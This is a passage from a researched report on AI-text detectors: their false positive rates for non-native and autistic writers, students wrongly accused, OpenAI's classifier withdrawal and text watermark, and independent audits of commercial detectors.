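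The detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on documents from before 2023, which are very unlikely to have been written or edited with ChatGPT. These extremes are hard to interpret. Four simple detectors flagged nearly every document, but the researchers had converted their raw scores to a common scale, and the cutoff may have been in the wrong place. The researchers also tested no AI-written texts, so it is unclear whether those would have scored even higher, or whether the detectors with rates near 0% would have caught any AI writing.

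The figure for OpenAI's 2019 detector is also doubtful. Park and colleagues report that it flagged 93% of the original documents, but it flagged only 2 of the 18 human texts in the test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues. Academic style may explain part of the difference. The labels may also have been swapped. The detector gives one probability for "real" and one for "fake", and reading the wrong one would turn a rate of 7% into 93%.

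The effect of editing is more informative, because each detector applied the same cutoff to both versions of a document. Editing more than halved the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to just over 30%. The more the editors had changed, the further the scores tended to move, though the amount of editing explained only a small part of the variation. Better English can therefore make human writing look more or less like AI, depending on the detector, and a student has no way of knowing which kind the university uses.

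### Autistic writers

Some autistic people have suspected that AI detectors mistake their writing style for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's GPT-2 output detector. One group of posts came from 13 forums for autistic people, and the other came from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice.

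The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. It flagged shorter posts more often, and the autism forums had shorter posts, so the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% for the autism forums and 1.2% for the others. After they adjusted for perplexity, sentence length and other features, a post from an autism forum had 50% higher odds of being flagged.

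In absolute terms, this is about five extra flags per 1,000 posts, far smaller than the gap in the Stanford study. Chambers and Kelley argue that the true difference may be larger, because they could not confirm who was autistic and some autistic people will have posted in the general forums. But the topics also differed, and some of the later posts may have been written by AI. Perplexity does not explain the gap, since it was about the same in both groups.

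Chambers and Kelley also tried a second free detector, and its scores matched those from OpenAI's classifier to two decimal places. They suspected that the site was running OpenAI's model under another name. If so, a teacher who checked an essay with both would not have gotten an independent second result.

### What an accusation does

In 2023, Moira Olmsted was studying to become a teacher through online courses at Central Methodist University. Each week she had to write three short summaries of her reading. One received a zero, and her professor told her that a detector had flagged it as likely AI-generated. Olmsted told Davalos and Yin that the tool was Turnitin's. She explained that she writes formulaically because of her autism, and the university eventually changed the grade. But her professor warned her that another flag would count as plagiarism. She began recording her screen while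 she worked and tried to change her vocabulary and syntax.

Under that warning, a second flag counted as stronger proof, even though the same style could easily set off the same detector again. *AI and academic misconduct*, a summary from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, describes a student in a similar position. The student received a zero after detection software flagged an essay, although their university had already accepted that an earlier flag on their work was wrong.

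In another case, which the OIA published in July 2025, Turnitin's detector flagged an international student's coursework. The university decided after an oral examination that the student had not shown a good understanding of the work, and gave it a zero. The student said that they had forgotten parts of the work because so much time had passed since they submitted it, and that they had used the writing assistant Grammarly, believing second-language students were allowed to. The OIA found the complaint justified, but such a ruling concerns how a university handled a case and does not establish who wrote the coursework. The OIA's guidance, issued with the cases, urged universities to consider whether detectors might be biased against disabled students and those whose first language is not English, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection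 tool*.

Teachers do not always read the scores correctly either. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) reported that Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, lost marks because a program, which it did not name, gave her work a 30.76% probability of AI use. Taken at face value, that score means she probably wrote the work herself. Her teacher came to believe her after a meeting with Ostovitz's mother. Ostovitz now runs every assignment through several detectors and rewrites whatever they flag, which adds about half an hour each time. False positive rates do not include this extra work, because a text reworded until it passes counts as a correct result.

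Professional writers have started to do the same. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, has given up the dashes she used for decades, and sometimes leaves out a comma in the hope that the inconsistency will look human. She told NPR in October 2026 that a prospective client had rejected her sample after several detectors flagged it. The client said the decision was based on experience and fit. In May 2026, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, had compared the atmosphere around detectors to "witch hunts".

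## The July 2023 withdrawal and claims of reliable detection since

OpenAI announced the withdrawal in a note at the top of its January launch post, citing low accuracy. The classifier's own page returned a "Page Not Found" message with no explanation, as Goodwin (2023) reported in *OpenAI's AI Text Classifier no longer available*. Press coverage followed some days later. Futurism (2023) wrote the next week that OpenAI had "quietly" updated the post, and Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) said on 26 July that the update came "with little fanfare".

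In the note, OpenAI promised less for text than for audio and images. For text, it said it was researching "more effective provenance techniques", meaning ways to establish where a text came from. For audio and images, it had committed to "develop and deploy" mechanisms that would show users whether AI had generated them. The audio and image commitment closely follows one of the voluntary commitments by OpenAI and six other AI companies that the White House announced on 21 July 2023. That voluntary commitment did not cover text either.

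### What had changed since January

OpenAI had published the classifier's poor accuracy on the day of the launch, so accuracy alone does not explain why it withdrew the tool in July. The withdrawal note contained no new error rates, and OpenAI appears never to have published another evaluation. In the launch post, OpenAI said it was releasing the classifier to learn "whether imperfect tools like this one are useful", and in the note it said it was working to incorporate feedback. The feedback may have been that the classifier was not useful enough, but OpenAI did not say what it had heard or from whom.

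Newer models may have contributed to the withdrawal, since the classifier was less confident about GPT-4's paragraphs on cooling towers than about GPT-3.5's. But it still flagged most of the GPT-4 paragraphs, and OpenAI had said at launch that it could retrain such tools. Bad results from outside tests are a less likely reason, because the classifier made fewer errors in most of those tests than on OpenAI's own challenge set.

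Another possibility is that OpenAI worried about what teachers were doing with the results. The note does not mention this, but OpenAI's later guidance for teachers, *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, explains that detectors were not reliable enough when teachers might make judgments with "potentially lasting consequences" for students. If so, OpenAI's view of the stakes could have changed while the error rates stayed the same.

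Some commentators drew a much broader conclusion. According to Times Higher Education, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW Sydney, argued that if OpenAI had given up despite its inside knowledge of its own models, there was probably no hope for outsiders such as Turnitin. Futurism agreed. But the classifier made little use of that knowledge, since it was trained on model output that outsiders could also collect. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about what a better-trained detector could do.

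### Was the notice enough?

OpenAI's conduct is defensible because it removed a tool it no longer considered good enough, plainly gave an unflattering reason, and left the original post online with its error rates and warnings.

However, only people who went back to a six-month-old post would see the note. A teacher who had bookmarked the classifier found a missing page and could easily have taken it for a technical fault. The note also did not advise teachers on results they already had, which some may still have been relying on in misconduct cases. Users had needed an OpenAI account, so the company presumably could have contacted them. Goodwin, Futurism and Times Higher Education describe only the note and the missing page. Withdrawing the classifier was a responsible decision, but the announcement poorly served the people most likely to have acted on its mistakes.

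The withdrawal had little effect on the wider use of detectors. Turnitin said it had checked 65 million essays in three months and that 98% of its customers had adopted its detector, according to Times Higher Education.

### OpenAI's advice to teachers

Later in 2023, OpenAI published answers to teachers' questions alongside a guide to using ChatGPT in class. It wrote of AI detectors, including its own, that "none of these have proven to reliably distinguish" AI writing from human writing, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Prompts Teachers To Use ChatGPT at School This Year* reported.

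By September 2026, OpenAI had narrowed its answer on whether detectors work to "In short, not in our experience". It said it could not comment on the usefulness of other developers' tools, but on the same page it wrote that detectors in general "cannot" accurately identify AI-generated content.

The guidance also describes mistakes that the launch post did not mention. OpenAI's detector had labeled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. There were also signs that it could disproportionately affect students who had learned English as a second language and students whose writing was formulaic or concise. The five lab reports that the classifier wrongly flagged were written in this formulaic or concise style. OpenAI gives no error rates for these groups and does not say when it noticed the problem, so it is unclear whether it could have warned teachers in January 2023.

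### A watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's research on text provenance had produced a watermark, a statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's text during generation. A watermark detector checks for that pattern, so it does not depend on whether the style seems human. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI confirmed in August 2024 that it had built a watermark, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it.

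In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI called the method "highly accurate" and said it survived local changes such as paraphrasing. It gave several reasons for not releasing it:

- Translating the text or rewording it with another AI model could remove the watermark. So could asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI said this made evasion "trivial".
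- Even a low false positive rate would produce many false flags across a large volume of text. With one false flag per 1,000 human essays, for example, 65 million of them would produce 65,000.
- The watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.
- Audio and images seemed to pose higher risks, so OpenAI had given them priority.

The concern about non-native speakers is that a watermark would correctly flag those who had used AI, including a student who wrote an essay alone and then had ChatGPT correct the English. This differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues measured, in which detectors flagged people who had not used AI.

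OpenAI's list did not mention a commercial reason. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Willison (2024), reported that nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. In the same survey, 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations. Willison, a programmer, argued that watermarking would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to a model without a watermark.

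### The watermark of October 2026

That calculation changed when the EU's AI Act began requiring companies, on 2 August 2026, to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models that month, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. OpenAI followed on 5 October with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The company said it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks, and that business customers anywhere could turn the feature on for some models, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

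The method, called textGrain, slightly changes the odds when a model chooses its next word. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in *China Science Daily*, gives a simplified example from Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper. A model completing "the weather today is very ..." might be equally likely to choose "warm" or "cold". A secret key raises the chance of one word to 70% and lowers the other to 30%. Half of possible keys favor "warm" and half favor "cold", so the watermark favors neither word on average. Anyone with the right key can count how often a text contains the favored words.

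A passage with 100 such choices will contain about 70 favored words if it is watermarked and about 50 if it is not. A detector that requires at least 62 favored words will flag about 1% of unwatermarked passages and catch about 97% of watermarked ones. With only 20 choices, the detector must require at least 16 favored words to keep false positives below 1%, and it then catches only 24% of watermarked passages.

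OpenAI's real results show the same dependence on length. Rijo reported that, with a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. Detection was much worse for mathematics, where writers have less freedom to choose words.

Editing quickly weakens the watermark. In texts of 400 tokens, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to 樊. This is probably because the key works together with the preceding words, so replacing one word also disturbs the choices after it. If each choice depended on the three words before it, replacing a quarter of the words at random would leave about 32% of the choices intact (0.75 to the fourth power).

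In the school where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 80 AI essays and nine human ones. About 90% of its flags would be right, compared with 24% for OpenAI's classifier. But the 90% figure depends on all the AI essays coming from a watermarked OpenAI model and nobody editing them. At the 17% detection rate, the detector would flag 17 AI essays and nine human ones. Li also cautioned that a watermark does not show how much of a text a person wrote.

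OpenAI released this detector far more cautiously than the classifier. Rijo reported that only approved researchers and expert organizations can apply to use it, and that the company cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The public can already check images and audio with a tool that OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced for images in May and extended to audio in July.

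### Turnitin's 1%

Turnitin made much stronger claims than OpenAI had. Before releasing its detector in spring 2023, it said the tool identified 97% of writing by ChatGPT and GPT-3 and wrongly flagged less than 1% of human texts, according to Times Higher Education's *Turnitin announces AI detector with '97 per cent accuracy'*. EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* reported that the company said it kept the false positive rate this low by flagging text only when it was "98 percent sure" that AI had written it.

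Within two months, Turnitin acknowledged a "higher incidence of false positives" in documents where the detector put the share of AI writing below 20%. K-12 Dive noted that Turnitin did not disclose the rate. Turnitin began marking such scores with an asterisk, raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, and changed how it scored the beginnings and ends of documents. It now claimed a false positive rate below 1% only for documents with scores above 20%. It checked this figure by running the detector on 800,000 academic texts written before ChatGPT's release, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* put the rate for single sentences at around 4%.

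By 14 May 2023, Turnitin's detector had processed 38.5 million submissions and rated 9.6% of them, about 3.7 million, as more than 20% AI-written, K-12 Dive reported. If people had written nearly all the submissions, a false positive rate of 1% would account for as many as 385,000 of those flags, about one in ten. Most flags would still have been right, so Turnitin's figure, if accurate, describes a far better detector than OpenAI's, but the evidence for that figure came from the company's own tests.

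### Workado's 98%

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case over another accuracy claim. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, had advertised that its detector was more than 98% accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company lacked evidence for this. The complaint alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing text. OpenAI's classifier had a gap in academic writing.

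The FTC reported 53% accuracy on non-academic text, and one of its officials said in the agency's announcement that the product did "no better than a coin toss". According to the FTC's official notice, the 53% refers to AI-generated text, which would make it a detection rate. A detector that catches 53% of AI text and flags almost no human text is far better than a coin toss, but the notice gives no false positive rate, so the comparison may be too harsh or too kind. Advertised accuracy can also mislead when the two error rates aren't given separately. In the school with 100 AI essays among 1,000, a program that called every essay human would be 90% accurate but detect none of the AI essays.

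The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* by Frankfurt Kurnit. Because Workado settled, no court tested the allegations. The order bars the company from making claims about its detectors without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado also had to email eligible customers about the settlement.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

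*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a large independent test, shows how far some detectors had improved by 2025. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: news articles, blog posts, novel excerpts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They had four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, write a matching text for each. They tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one that, like OpenAI's 2019 detector, used RoBERTa and GPT-2 output.

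The table shows the results when any score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag. The ranges in the last column cover the four language models.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Open-source RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

A low miss rate means little on its own. The open-source detector in the last row missed few AI texts because it flagged nearly everything.

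A score of 0.5 can also mean different things on different detectors, so Jabarian and Imas added a fairer comparison. They set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate that a school or company might tolerate. They then adjusted each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on their human texts and compared how much AI text each one missed. At a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit without losing accuracy. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did much better at a cap of 1%.

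OpenAI's classifier would have far exceeded both caps on the company's challenge set, even if only the strictest label counted as a flag.

Under the audit's strictest cap of 0.01%, or one false flag in 10,000 human texts, Pangram still missed only about 1% of the AI text from most models. But a sample of 1,992 texts is too small to establish a rate that low, since a single false flag would be 0.05%. Even with no false flags, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same texts they used for the comparison, which tends to make results look better than they would on new texts.

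Half of the human texts were excerpts from novels published before 2000, and some had no full stops, so a detector could have told those apart from AI text by punctuation alone. But Pangram also made almost no mistakes on news, blogs and résumés, which this does not explain. For long passages written entirely by AI or entirely by a person, the best detectors had become far more reliable than OpenAI's, and Walsh's pessimism about outsiders had proved wrong.

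Short texts remained harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate rose to 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and it missed more of the news passages written by two of the models. GPTZero missed much more short AI text, and OriginalityAI gave no score for some of these passages.

The gap between the products widened when Jabarian and Imas ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the texts in most categories, and OriginalityAI missed up to 21%. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

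The audit included no student essays and did not examine non-native writers separately, so it does not show whether these products share the gap that Al Ali and colleagues still found in Plagramme in 2026. It also did not cover human drafts that an AI had corrected or rephrased. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools set a strict limit on false positives, partly so that detectors rarely flag students who only had an AI correct their grammar. They accept that this would let more AI-written work through.
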